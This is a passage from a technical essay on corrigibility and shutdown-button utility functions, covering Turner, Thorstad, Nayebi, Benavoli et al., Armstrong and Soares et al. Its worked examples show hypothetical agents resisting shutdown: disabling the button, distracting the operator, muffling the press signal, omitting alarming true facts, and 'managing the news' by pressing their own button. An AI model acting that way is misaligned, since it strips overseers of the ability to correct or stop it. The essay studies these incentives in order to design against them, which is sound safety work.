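|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each observation history | 1 | 4 | 1/5 | 1/1025 |
| Each final observation | 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Each full history | 4 | 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each item in a row is equally likely to get the highest number, so the chance that dying is best equals the share of items that follow from choosing "die". A dead agent can still press keys in four orders. An observation-history utility treats these as one outcome because the screen is always blank, whereas a full-history utility counts them separately. Summed reward also gives 1/3 if each picture has one random reward. A living agent can repeat whichever of its two pictures has the higher reward, so dying is best only if the blank screen has the highest reward of the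 three.

In Turner's own environment the gap is far larger. With four pixels, ten moves after the first give a living agent 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible observation histories, while a dead agent has one. For rewards that depend on the state, he counts 16 possible final images against one, so at least 16/17 of the permutations of any such reward favour staying alive. (Every move flips exactly one pixel, so only eight of the 16 images can occur at a given last step. This lowers the share to 8/9, but the contrast with a million to one remains.) He infers that a random observation-history utility might be much more dangerous in a powerful agent than a random reward function.

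For utility functions over full histories, Turner finds no tendency toward living or dying. He proves this by pairing each history that begins with "die" with the history that begins with "live" and continues with the same keys. Swapping the utilities within every pair turns a function that favours living into one that favours dying, and the reverse, so the two kinds are equally common. There is no tendency toward any particular key later on either. An agent that maximises a random full-history utility function will therefore press keys in no discernible pattern, which Turner calls "random twitching". He concludes that the usual incentives to survive and gather resources come from caring about observations or states of the world.

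The swap relies on a deterministic environment. Turner expected no interesting tendency in a random environment, but he did not work that case out, and exact equality can fail there. Suppose a dead agent sees a blank screen, a living agent sees the result of a fair coin toss, and either then presses one of two keys. Each full history has a utility drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The dead agent can choose the higher of two utilities. The living agent can do the same after each result of the toss, but its expected utility is the average over heads and tails. If that average is s, the dead agent does better with probability 1 − s². The mean of s² is 17/36, so dying is best slightly more often than not, with probability 19/36, or about 53%.

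The contrast between observations and full histories also depends on what the screen shows. Turner notes that a designer can turn a full-history utility into an observation-history utility by including the agent's last action in its next observation. If the dead agent's screen displayed the keys it pressed, the first row of the table would be four against four, and the chance of dying would rise from 1/5 to 1/2.

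More importantly, every utility function over observation histories is also a utility function over full histories that ignores actions. If a designer wants a bright picture on the last screen and writes that goal as a function of the full history, the agent has the same incentive to stay alive as it would if the function took only observations. Including actions lets the designer write a different utility function, but the designer still has to specify it.

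### Whether the counts tell us anything about agents people build

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) gives reasons to doubt that counts of this kind predict behaviour. He criticises an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues about rewards attached to states, not the comparison of history utilities, but several of his objections also apply here. In that theorem, "most" refers to permutations, as it does in the fractions for the correction environment. Most permutations count against shutdown because shutdown leaves the agent only one state to stay in.

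Thorstad objects that the theorem assumes almost nothing about the designers, when we want to know how agents will behave given the choices designers make. Counting over all permutations shows at most that designers need to use some judgement. Showing that they will fail would take a further argument. He gives the example of an agent who can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. If the true moral values of these four acts are all different, helping comes first in only a quarter of their permutations, but nobody would infer from this that a person with ordinary decency will probably harm her.

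He also asks whose point of view the count represents. An agent acts on the utility it has and on its uncertainty about that utility, so other permutations of the numbers don't affect its decision. The count can still describe how easily a designer might have ended up with a different function, but only if designers have very little control over the result.

In one of his objections, Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. In each state, the agent does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most permutations favour going there. The same happens in the example with the keys and the screen. If the dead agent can choose among three pictures of sheep at each of its two steps, it has nine observation histories to the living agent's four, and the chance that dying is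 best rises from 1/5 to 9/13. A defender of the theorem might say that a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep are all much alike and value them equally. But then the agent's choice depends on how it values states, rather than on how many there are. If the defender instead accepts that the agent would go to Dreamland, then providing a Dreamland would be an easy solution to the shutdown problem.

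The first answer seems clearly right, and it applies to reassuring and alarming counts alike. The 1/2 for full histories isn't evidence that a designed full-history utility will be harmless, just as the 1/5 for observation histories isn't evidence that a designed observation-history utility will be harmful. In a discussion of Shah's argument, Turner allowed that the functions people provide may not resemble random ones, but he thought the results still told us a lot about the underlying pressures. That is fair if we take the pressures to be conditional. The table shows how an incentive to survive arises when a utility treats everything a dead agent might do as one outcome but keeps a living agent's options separate. Thorstad's objections apply to the step from this mechanism to a forecast, not to the mechanism itself.

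### Summed rewards and a flag for memory

Most reinforcement learning uses summed reward, which keeps more of the history than a final-state utility but less than a full-history utility. What it can express depends on how the task is specified. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* considers tasks specified as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of runs, each described by its states and actions. In the strict sense, a reward function expresses a set of acceptable policies if all of them are optimal and every other policy is worse. In a looser sense, the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each is better than every unacceptable one.

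The rule about the robot's bell shows the difference. The operators accept "ring and cap", "ring and leave" and "silent and leave", and they reject "silent and cap". If the state doesn't record whether the bell rang, no summed reward can make the first three equal and the fourth worse. A summed reward can still fit the rule in the looser sense, where each acceptable run only has to score higher than the unacceptable one. Giving 1 for ringing and 1 for leaving the button alone does this, since the acceptable runs total 1, 2 and 1, and the unacceptable one totals 0. But a robot that maximises this reward will always ring and leave. It will never cap the button for cleaning, though the operators would have been happy with that too.

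For some tasks, even the looser standard can't be met. Suppose the robot passes two bells and must ring exactly one of them, no matter which. By the same addition as in the single-bell case, "first only" and "second only" must together total as much as "both" and "neither", so at least one acceptable run does no better than an unacceptable one. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* includes a task with the same structure, in which the agent must take each of two actions in exactly one of two states, and notes its resemblance to the "exclusive or" of logic. In another of its examples, an agent on a grid may move in any direction, provided it always moves in the same one.

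Such tasks are not rare, at least in small environments. The researchers drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, mostly with four states and three actions, and checked whether some reward function expressed each set. Nearly every setting had sets that no reward function could express, and the share that one could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The check uses a linear program that either finds a suitable reward function or establishes that none exists, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

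Even if a task can be expressed by some reward function in each of several environments, there may be no single reward function that expresses it in all of them. This matters when designers don't know which environment their agent will work in. Shah's utility function avoids the problem because it scores the agent's actions against a policy that already covers every possible history. A reward function is shorter, but whether it expresses the task can depend on the environment.

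All these limits concern rewards that are Markov in a given set of states, as *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) makes explicit. A designer who can add to the state can avoid many of them. The rule about capping needs only one extra bit, a flag m that starts at 0 and changes to 1 when the robot rings the bell. The reward is −5 for capping the button while m = 0, and 0 for everything else.

| Run | Flag at the second step | Total reward |
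|---|---|---|
| ring, cap | 1 | 0 |
| ring, leave | 1 | 0 |
| silent, cap | 0 | −5 |
| silent, leave | 0 | 0 |

These are the four values the operators wanted. The two-bell task also needs one flag, which records whether the first bell has rung. The robot gets 1 for ringing the first bell, 1 for ringing the second while the flag is 0, and −1 for ringing the second while the flag is 1. "First only" and "second only" both total 1, and "both" and "neither" total 0. The flag has to track whether the bell actually rang. If it is a memory cell that the robot can overwrite, the robot may find it easier to change the cell than to ring the bell, which is the same problem as the forged logbook.

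Other kinds of memory work the same way. Suppose a designer values a first success at 1 but a second at only 0.2 more, because reliability matters more than output. The reward for a success then depends on how many came before, so the state must include a running count. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) lists risk-sensitive tasks like this one among three classes of task that cause problems for Markov rewards. The other two are tasks with several objectives and "modal" tasks, which concern what is possible and not only what happens, such as ensuring that the operators can always reach the button.

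Each yes-or-no flag added to the state doubles the number of possible states. Ten flags multiply it by 1,024, and a complete record of 50 binary actions and 50 binary observations multiplies it by about 10³⁰. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* sets aside rewards that depend on the whole history, partly because an agent could hardly learn them with so many states. A designer therefore has to choose a few facts about the past to record. It is easy to record whether the bell rang or whether somebody pressed the button. Recording whether the agent misled its operators also takes only one bit, but nobody knows how to compute that bit.

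Even a utility function over full histories cannot rank one policy above another if they differ only in situations that neither ever reaches. The simplest counterexample in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* is a pair of policies that differ only in a state neither reaches, so they earn the same rewards under any reward function. Similarly, if an agent is certain that nobody will press its shutdown button, a policy of stopping after a press and a policy of ignoring it produce the same histories with the same probabilities. The two policies therefore have equal expected utility under any full-history utility, including the one fitted to the corrigible policy. If the agent instead gives a press a probability of 0.001, then under that fitted utility obeying has an expected utility of 1 and ignoring has 0.999.

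## Penalising forbidden acts and ranking safety above the task

A utility function much shorter than Shah's can already make an agent leave its button alone. Turner, who posts online as TurnTrout, gave one in the discussion of *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent*, his essay on the three-location environment. He credited it to AI_WAIFU, a user of the chat server of EleutherAI, a research collective:

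u(h) = 0 if the agent takes "disable" at any point in h, and u(h) = R(last state) otherwise.

Here R gives every final state a positive reward. The designer doesn't need to know how the agent should do its job, and the only fact they need about the past is whether "disable" has occurred.

In the button example, disabling the button is now worth 0 instead of 9, while leaving it alone is still worth 7 and provoking a press is still worth 0. The agent therefore leaves the button alone. It has no drive to be corrected, because a press adds nothing to its utility and takes away its chance of finishing the task. The rule also doesn't need to be adjusted to the value of the task. If the task turns out to be worth 40, leaving the button alone is worth 28 and disabling it is still worth 0. A fixed penalty of 8 would fail here, because disabling the button would be worth 40 − 1 − 8 = 31, which is more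 than 28.

R must be positive, because otherwise zero is not the worst result. Suppose the agent has broken something valuable, and every final state it can still reach is worth −4. It would then disable the button, because doing so would raise its utility to 0. A designer can prevent this by adding the same constant to every reward. In the button example, an agent that provokes a press and is then stopped has a utility of −1, so the constant must be more than 1. With a constant of 2, leaving is worth 9, provoking 2 and disabling 0.

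### Routes that the rule does not name

Suppose the robot can also distract the operator by calling her into another room, where she cannot press the button. The designer did not think of this act, which reduces the robot's utility by 1. Distracting her gives a utility of 10 − 1 = 9, which is more than 7, so the robot does it. If the designer adds "distract" to the list, the robot may wait until the building is empty or stack boxes in front of the button.

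The rule removes the robot's incentive to use one method of preventing a press, but the robot still has a reason to prevent one. A press has probability 0.3 and would reduce the robot's utility by 10, so the robot will give up as much as 3 units of utility to use any unlisted method that rules a press out. A method that lowers the probability of a press to p and reduces utility by c is worth using whenever 10 · (0.3 − p) > c. More methods meet this condition when the task is more valuable.

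*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives an example in which blocking one way of resisting shutdown leads an AI to use another. The AI picks an action and also chooses whether to obey or ignore requests to stop. It gets nothing if it stops, so when it expects a request, its best choice is to take its preferred action and ignore the request. If the designers make requests impossible to ignore, its best choice becomes a different action, "unplug", combined with a now harmless promise to obey. The paper describes the open problem as finding goals that give an AI no incentive to resist, even when nobody can list all the ways it could.

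A rule that instead forbids the effect, scoring at zero any act that makes a press less likely, can also rule out careful work, which nobody wants to forbid. For example, the operators might press with probability 0.3 if the robot works carelessly and 0.1 if it works carefully. The designer therefore still has to separate good ways of avoiding a press from bad ones, which the list of acts was meant to do.

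### Presses that never reach the agent

A full history contains only the agent's actions and observations, so it can omit a button press that the agent did not observe. Suppose the robot learns of a press through a radio receiver, and it can turn the volume down at a loss of 1 unit of utility. If the operator then presses the button, the robot hears nothing and carries on. Its history is "turn down, no press, work", the same as if she had not pressed the button. The utility function must therefore assign both cases the same utility. If that utility is 9, the robot turns the volume down.

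The designer can instead score the history by what probably happened. Once the volume is down, there is still a 0.3 chance that she pressed. If working through an actual press is worth 0, the history is worth 0.7 · 9 = 6.3, so the robot leaves the volume alone, which is worth 7. The robot has this preference only because turning the volume down reduces the value of its work from 10 to 9. Without that reduction, the two options would tie at 7. Valuing work through an actual press at −10 gives a safer margin, because the history is then worth 0.7 · 9 − 0.3 · 10 = 3.3. Staying ignorant no longer helps the robot, but the designer needs a model of the world in which "press" means a hand on the button and not a signal in the receiver.

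### Ties, and two verdicts

Turner later added that under AI_WAIFU's utility, manipulation can still be among the best policies. The function gives equal utility to any two histories that avoid "disable" and end in the same state, so tricking the operators into pressing the button when they were about to press it anyway is as good as waiting. If the trick also saves the robot a little effort, manipulation is strictly better. Turner noted that attainable utility preservation, his penalty measured relative to doing nothing, does not have this problem.

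A commenter on the same essay described utilities over full histories as both too broad and too narrow. They are too broad because they can assign different values to action sequences with identical effects. They are too narrow because "humans have control over the AI" is a claim about what would happen if the humans intervened, and if nobody presses the button, the history can be the same whether or not a press would have worked.

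Turner called this rule hacky too, because it picks out the bad action directly, without any reasoning about alternatives. Holtman defends such prohibitions on the grounds that corrigibility is a preference about methods, which seems right about the kind of input the utility function needs. A function with that input departs from Thornley's premise that agents don't care about button manipulation as such. But the distracted operator case supports Turner's complaint, because a list of bad methods does not capture what makes them bad.

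### Five terms in order of priority

AI_WAIFU's utility function ranks every history without "disable" above every history with it, but an agent uncertain about the result of an act will still risk disabling the button for a higher payoff. Suppose a shortcut doubles the task's payoff to 20 but has a 0.2 chance of cutting the button's wire, which the designer counts as disabling. The shortcut is worth 0.8 · 0.7 · 20 = 11.2, so the agent takes it. A designer who wants safety to come first has to weight it so heavily that no task payoff can outweigh it.

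Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, develops this idea in a version of the "off-switch game". An assistant considering an action can take it immediately (which also disables the switch), wait for a human to approve or stop it, or switch itself off. It can also send the human a message. Neither sees the whole state of the world, but the game's history includes the true state as well as what each observed. The terms of the utility can therefore depend on facts the assistant missed, although it still has to estimate them when it chooses.

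| Order | Term | Value in one round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off |
| 2 | Access to the switch | minus the change in the probability that the switch works, compared with doing nothing |
| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise |
| 4 | Low impact | minus the average change in a set of other measures, compared with doing nothing |
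| 5 | Task | usefulness of the result, between −B and B |

The total utility is α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, with each weight larger than the next. Three further conditions keep the higher terms dominant:

- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₄ > (2B/c)α₅, where c is the smallest penalty above zero that the low-impact term can impose.

Suppose B = 10, c = 0.1 and the task has a weight of 1. The last condition then requires α₄ to exceed 200. The weights 340, 230, 220, 210 and 1 satisfy all three conditions. The lowest score an assistant can get while waiting comes from lying, having the greatest possible impact and failing at the task, for a total of 340 − 220 − 210 − 10 = −100. The highest score it can get without waiting is −340 + 220 + 10 = −110, so waiting always scores higher. Among policies that wait, telling the truth scores at least 210 higher than lying. Among the truthful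 ones, avoiding even the smallest impact scores at least 1 higher, because it adds 21 and the task score can differ by at most 20.

Nayebi proves that every optimal policy in the one-round game waits, preserves the switch, tells the truth, minimises its impact and only then pursues the task. The proof doesn't need the second term, switch preservation, because only acting at once disables the switch in this game, so an assistant that waits has already preserved it. Under the theorem, the assistant must also wait before every action where waiting is possible, so a job of fifty actions needs fifty approvals. *Corrigibility Transformation* claims in its abstract that existing work specifies no goals that are both corrigible and competitive with alternatives, and an agent that needs this much supervision may well not be competitive.

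Nayebi presents the five terms as a way round his own impossibility result. Under that result, no single reward function satisfies all of the 2015 requirements in every environment where shutdown brings zero reward for ever, catastrophic states bring positive reward, and the agent can replace all its later rewards with a constant more than twice as high as any genuine one. But the five terms also add up to a single number, so the proposal can't avoid the result by separating them. The assistant waits because the sum rewards waiting, and because the one-round game has no action that overwrites the rewards.

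Corrigibility alone also does not make the assistant useful. In Nayebi's example, acting is worth −2 to the human, stopping is worth −1, and the human approves everything. A perfectly deferential assistant therefore acts, and the human gets −2. Carey and Everitt's theorem rules out such a loss if the human is vigilant and immediate shutdown has a non-negative expected value.

### Errors and longer runs

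A real system would have to learn these terms and would plan imperfectly. For one round, Nayebi bounds the probability that the assistant fails to wait, lies or has an avoidable impact:

P(failure) ≤ (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) · (planning error + 4 · model error).

The Δs are the smallest margins by which waiting, truthfulness and low impact score higher than the alternatives. In the example they are 10, 210 and 1, which makes the first factor about 1.1. To keep the probability of failure below 1% with perfect planning, the error in the learned utility must stay below about 0.0023, on a scale where a single lie changes the total by 440. Wider margins relax this limit, but using a larger weight to widen them also magnifies any error in the term it multiplies.

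The abstract refers to terms learned to a given mean-squared error, but the theorem limits the largest error over all histories. The average error can be small even when the error in a rare history is large. If that large error makes a forbidden act look good, a maximising agent has a reason to bring the rare history about.

Over many rounds, the assistant maximises a sum in which each round counts γ times as much as the one before. Replacing an unapproved act with waiting improves the current round but may change all the later ones, so the proof requires each margin to exceed the most that could be lost in later rounds. That maximum loss is 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. Nayebi acknowledges in an appendix that when γ is 1/2 or more, no increase in α₁ is enough to meet this requirement. The margin for waiting is always below 2α₁, and the possible loss is then above it.

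The appendix gives 1/3 as the limit for γ in the best case, but the order of the weights makes it lower. The margin for low impact is below α₄, while M is above 4α₄, because three of the other weights are larger than α₄. The condition can therefore hold only if γ/(1 − γ) is below 1/8, which means γ is below 1/9. An assistant with such a γ gives the round after next less than 1/81 of the weight of the present one. For larger γ, Nayebi suggests clipping extreme rewards. Clipping the rewards in every round to the same range does not help when γ is 1/2 or more, because it shrinks the margins along with the possible loss.

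The gap in the proof matters because the term that rewards deference can give the assistant a reason to override the human. Suppose γ is 0.9, ten rounds remain, and the human will stop the assistant now if it waits but would approve everything later. If the assistant waits, it earns one point for deference and is then stopped, after which the definitions appear to give it no further points for deference. If it acts without approval, it loses one point now and earns one in each of the nine later rounds, for a discounted total of −1 + 5.5 = 4.5. Shah's point for each step created the same incentive when a press could end the run early.

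When the conditions hold and there are no errors, the theorem gives a failure probability of zero for the whole run. Small errors quickly spoil the guarantee, because the bound grows with the sum of 1/γᵗ over the rounds. For γ below 1/9 and ten rounds, that sum is over 400 million. The theorem also covers gradual loss of control, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if the assistant never fails, the theorem only guarantees that the chance of this measure passing 0.5 within ten rounds is at most about 99%.

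### Agents altered by an attacker

The many-round theorem assumes that any subagent inherits the five terms unchanged. An attacker might overwrite them, so Nayebi asks whether anyone could check an altered agent. He proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility.

The proof uses the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no program can determine for every program whether it eventually stops. For any program P, one can build an agent that does nothing but run P, then disables its button if P stops. A checker that could determine for every such agent whether it ever disables its button could also determine for every program whether it stops, which is impossible. The same construction works for almost any behaviour, not only corrigibility. The result leaves open whether someone can prove a particular agent safe.

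Limiting the check to a fixed number of steps makes it more manageable. Nayebi claims that a test that simulates the agent repeatedly can decide whether it is safe over that period in a reasonable time. His definition of safety requires violations to have probability zero, but the test passes an agent if the estimated frequency of violations is below 1/4. An agent that disables its shutdown button in one run out of a hundred would normally pass. An altered agent could also behave well until the tested period ends. For this reason, and because no general safety filter exists, Nayebi recommends repeated audits in slides on the work. He lets the acceptable probability of failure depend on where the agent is deployed.

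### Levels that no amount of work can outweigh

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue against using finite weights. In their model, a human tells a robot either to shut down or to stay on, and the robot gets a bonus for complying in addition to the value of its work. The bonus must depend on the instruction, because a fixed preference for being on would make the robot block shutdown, and a fixed preference for being off would make it cause shutdown.

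A finite bonus can be too small when tasks accumulate. If each task is worth 10 and the bonus is 25, the robot obeys a shutdown instruction that makes it give up two tasks, but ignores one that makes it give up three. If the bonus is infinite, a robot told to stay on gets a total of infinity whether it does a task worth 10 or one worth 3, so it has no reason to do the better one.

Benavoli and colleagues therefore replace the single number with an ordered pair, compliance first and work second. The robot compares the first entries, and the second only if the first are equal. It prefers (1, 3) to (0, 1,000), and (1, 10) to (1, 3). Such preferences are "non-Archimedean", meaning that no amount of the lower good outweighs any amount of the higher one. The pair can express the desired behaviour for any number of tasks. The researchers also advise designers to build in the first entry instead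 of having the robot learn it from people's choices. If the training data omit whether the human had asked for a shutdown, the robot learns to prefer whichever state people chose more often.

Strict priority causes problems when results are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that ranks "do not kill" above everything else. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so the robot may refuse to fetch coffee by car. They think compliance with shutdown is easier to handle, because the instruction is clear and other safeguards can deal with the consequences, such as a pilot who takes over from an autopilot. But a safeguard like this only makes the shutdown itself safe. The robot may still neglect its work to become slightly more likely to obey. Suppose a robot has a 0.999999 chance of obeying a press of the shutdown button while it works, and a 0.9999999 chance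 while it stands beside the button. If it compares expected values level by level, it will stand beside the button for ever, however valuable its work is.

Finite weights avoid this paralysis by allowing some trade between safety and the task. With the weights in the example above, failing to wait lowers the deference part of the total by 680. An action with a 1% chance of going ahead before approval arrives therefore lowers that part by 6.8 on average, and the assistant will take it if it expects the action to add more than that to the task part. Nayebi suggests a tolerance for the low-impact term, so that changes below some threshold count as zero. A similar tolerance at the top level would end the robot's paralysis over its button. But an agent could use the tolerance repeatedly. If it may lower the chance that the button works by 0.01 in each round, fifty rounds could lower it by 0.5.

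### When the highest term is wrong

Giving a term priority over the task, whether finite or infinite, does not help if the term measures the wrong thing. The button example shows this with two possible top terms.

| First action | Avoids "disable" | Operators can still stop it | Expected task utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Disable | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Distract | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Provoke | 1 | 1 | 0 |

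If the top term is "avoids 'disable'", three actions tie on it, and the agent chooses to distract the operator because that scores 9. Multiplying the term by a million or ranking it infinitely higher doesn't change the choice, because the three actions still tie. The agent leaves the button alone if the top term is instead "operators can still stop it", and a weight of 3 would be enough.

The compliance term of Benavoli and colleagues applies clearly to instructions the human has already given. In the button example, the robot acts before the operator decides whether to shut it down. If it distracts her, she never gives the instruction, so the robot complies with everything it was told and also finishes its work. Their model doesn't cover this case because it takes the human's instruction as given.

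Nayebi's lower terms penalise some of the behaviour that the deference term misses. A robot that proposed fitting a faulty sensor would lose utility under the second and fourth terms, because they compare the result with what would have happened without it. But a robot can also wait for approval and influence the reply with true statements. Suppose the operator stops the robot with probability 0.1 if it reports only that the job is on schedule, and with probability 0.6 if it adds that there is a smell of burning. Both reports are true. If a finished job is worth 10 and a stopped one 0, the shorter report has an expected utility of 9 and the fuller one 4. The robot would have no reason to leave out the smell if the task term correctly counted the damage from a fire, but operators need a button most when the task term is wrong.

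Nayebi answers that the low-impact term blocks true but misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes. Whether it does depends on which measures the designer includes. One measure Nayebi proposes is the highest probability with which anyone could switch the agent off. The short report doesn't lower that probability, because a reassured operator can still switch the agent off. The designer would need another measure that tracks what the operator hasn't been told.

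In a real system, a term's name describes what it measures even less accurately. The 2025 version of Nayebi's paper suggests readily available measures to stand in for the terms when the system is a language model, such as the probability that the model produces a stop marker for deference, and factual accuracy for truthfulness. It describes the remaining work as ordinary machine learning. The version published in 2026 instead says that the results are not a turn-key solution for current language models. A model could readily produce stop markers and still have learned to keep people from asking it to stop. If the deference term rewards that behaviour, the lower-ranked terms can't correct the mistake, because the weights ensure that they never outweigh it.

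## Compensating terms that make an agent indifferent to the button

A compensating term adds an amount to the robot's utility after a press, so that being stopped is worth as much as carrying on. This removes the robot's reason for avoiding a press, whereas a penalty for disabling the button leaves that reason in place and is meant to outweigh it. Soares and colleagues compare such a penalty to a cooling element added to a toaster that burns bread. They argue that nobody should build an agent that searches for gaps in its penalties, even if it will probably find none.

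### Armstrong's detonator

The idea comes from Stuart Armstrong's 2010 report *Utility indifference*. Armstrong imagines an AI whose goals nobody fully understands, and a person ready to blow it up if it turns against humanity. The AI could first take control of the explosives or the person, but it would have no reason to do so if it valued being blown up as much as a successful rebellion. The designers can't simply assign that value, because they don't know how much the AI values a rebellion, or even which plans would count as one.

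Armstrong's solution is to calculate the correction from the AI's own utility function u. Let X be a random event, such as a quantum measurement, that sets off the explosives if its outcome is 1 and does nothing if its outcome is 0. Take all the possible worlds that share the same history up to X. Let U₁ be the average utility of those in which X = 1, and U₀ the average of those in which X = 0. The new utility function v is

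v(w) = u(w) if X = 0 in world w,

v(w) = u(w) − U₁ + U₀ if X = 1 in world w.

The average of v over the worlds with an explosion is U₁ − U₁ + U₀ = U₀, which is also the average over the worlds without one. If the AI expects a utility of 50 from carrying on and 2 from being destroyed, the correction adds 48 to the utility of every world with an explosion. Each history has its own correction, so if the AI's prospects improve from 50 to 80, the correction rises to 78. A fixed reward for being stopped can't adjust this way, so it fails for an agent that wins the lottery.

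*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes the same idea with a shutdown button. The button sends a signal along a wire, where a random event either lets the signal through or, very rarely, blocks it. The AI is indifferent between these two outcomes, so the designers only have to define the event on the wire, not what it means to press a button. If the signal could never fail, U₀ would be an average over no worlds. The 2010 report recommends a quantum event, or a coin toss in a chaotic environment, partly to avoid this problem and partly to keep the probability constant.

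### The 2015 formula

Soares and colleagues adapt the idea to their three-step model, in which each triple (a₁, o, a₂) is a full history. Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), which extends the approach to many steps, accordingly describes the 2015 utility as a function of the agent's entire run. Let U_N be the utility for the normal task, and U_S a utility that is highest when the agent shuts down properly. The combined utility is

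U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_N(a₁, o, a₂) if nobody presses the button,

U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if somebody does,

with the compensating term

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

Because f depends on the first action, a final-state utility could include it only if the final state recorded that action.

The term doesn't depend on a₂, so after a press the agent can no longer influence it. The agent therefore picks the a₂ with the highest U_S, which means that it shuts down. To see what it does before a press, we can work out what it expects in each case. If somebody presses, it expects E[U_S | press; a₁] + f(a₁), which equals E[U_N | no press; a₁]. If nobody presses, it expects E[U_N | no press; a₁] as well. For any probability p of a press,

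E[U; a₁] = p · E[U_N | no press; a₁] + (1 − p) · E[U_N | no press; a₁] = E[U_N | no press; a₁].

The agent therefore chooses whichever first action is best for the task in the cases where nobody presses the button. In the button example, being stopped is now worth 10, or 9 if the agent has given up 1 to interfere.

| First action | Probability of a press | Utility if nobody presses | Utility if somebody presses | Expected utility |
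|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0.3 | 10 | 10 | **10** |
| Disable | 0 | 9 | – | **9** |
| Provoke | 0.9 | 9 | 9 | **9** |
| Distract | 0 | 9 | – | **9** |

The agent leaves the button alone because the compensating term removes its motive for affecting whether the button is pressed in any way that lowers its utility, including ways the designer never thought of. A rule against "disable", by contrast, did not stop it from distracting the operator. An agent that would have given up as much as 3 units of utility to rule out a press will now give up nothing. If the task turns out to be worth 30, being stopped is also worth 30, and each kind of interference still lowers the total by 1.

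However, if a robot can distract the operator without any effort, it expects 10 whether or not it does so, and the formula doesn't determine which it chooses. If calling her away happened to speed up the work by 0.1, the robot would do it. For the same reason, it won't put any effort into repairing its button or making its successors obey one.

### Managing the news

The probability of a press no longer matters to the agent, but the circumstances of a press still do. Suppose the task is equally likely to succeed, which is worth 10, or fail, which is worth 0, and the agent can't affect the outcome. If presses are independent of success, half of the runs without a press succeed, and the agent's expected utility is 5.

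Now suppose the robot builds a small arm that presses the button exactly when the task is about to fail. Every run without a press is then a success, so E[U_N | no press] rises to 10. The robot gets 10 in the half of runs where the task succeeds, and it also gets 10 in the half where the arm presses the button, because the compensation depends on how well the unpressed runs went. The arm doesn't make the task more likely to succeed, yet the robot would give up almost 5 units of utility to build it.

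Soares and colleagues, whose example uses a coin toss instead of the task, call this "managing the news". The phrase comes from the philosopher David Lewis's criticism of evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it, whether or not the action causes anything good. The same incentive makes the agent favour gambles with large but unlikely payoffs. Instead of doing a job worth 10, the robot could buy a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of paying 1,000 and arrange for the button to be pressed unless the ticket wins. It would value this plan at 1,000, although the plan almost always ends with the robot shutting itself down without achieving anything. If it can't reach the button, it may commit itself to doing damage whenever the ticket loses, so that the programmers press it.

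The incentive can also lead the agent to prevent its operators from pressing the button. Suppose they press it in half of the runs in which the task is about to succeed, because the result looks alarming, and never press it otherwise. Then a quarter of all runs succeed without a press, and half fail without one. If the robot leaves the button working, its expected utility is 10 · 0.25/0.75, or about 3.33. Disabling the button subtracts 1 from its utility, which gives an expected utility of 5 − 1 = 4, so the robot disables it.

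This case matters more than the lottery because, when U_N is wrong, the operators may be alarmed by the same outcomes to which U_N assigns high utility. Soares and colleagues similarly warn that an agent has a reason to change its programmers if they would shut it down on hearing what it considers very good news.

Armstrong's wire avoids the problem as long as the agent can't affect the wire. The compensation then comes from runs in which the button was pressed but the signal didn't get through. If the arm presses the button only when the agent is about to fail, those runs end in failure and the compensation is 0. The arm is therefore worth 0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · 0 = 5, no more than doing nothing.

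But this agent plans as if the signal will never get through. It could press its own button and then stake 1,000 units to win 1 on a bet that the wire will block the signal. It would almost certainly lose, but the compensating term cancels the loss whenever the signal gets through, so only the 1 unit it might win affects its choice. Soares and colleagues acknowledge that Armstrong's version leads an agent to take bad gambles.

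### Separating the press from its causes

Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might remove the incentive to manage the news, but leave the details to later work. The usual tool is computer scientist Judea Pearl's do operator. Conditioning on "no press" keeps only the runs in which nobody happened to press the button. Calculating with do(no press) keeps every run and treats the button as held up by something outside the model, whatever the arm or the operators were about to do. If the robot has built its arm, conditioning leaves only the successes. With do(no press), the successes and failures keep their original proportions, so the plan is worth 5 minus the utility lost in building the arm. The suspicious operators also give the robot no reason to disable the button, because leaving it alone is worth 5 and disabling it is worth 4.

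Replacing E[U_N | no press] with E[U_N | do(no press)] in the compensating term alone doesn't remove the incentive. The robot gets 10 in the runs without a press and an average of 5 in the others, so the arm is worth 7.5, which is still more than 5. To remove the incentive, the compensation in each run has to match what the task would have yielded in that run without a press, which is 0 when the arm presses just before a failure. With this compensation, the agent's expected utility is E[U_N | do(no press); a₁].

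The drawback is that the agent plans as if nobody will press its button. Suppose the robot can increase the value of a finished job from 10 to 11 by taking apart the building's only lift and reassembling it at the end. If somebody stops the robot halfway, the residents are stranded, a loss of 100. With a 0.3 chance of a press, taking the lift apart changes the expected result by 0.7 · 1 − 0.3 · 100 = −29.3. The robot considers only the gain of 1, so it takes the lift apart. The original 2015 formula has the same fault.

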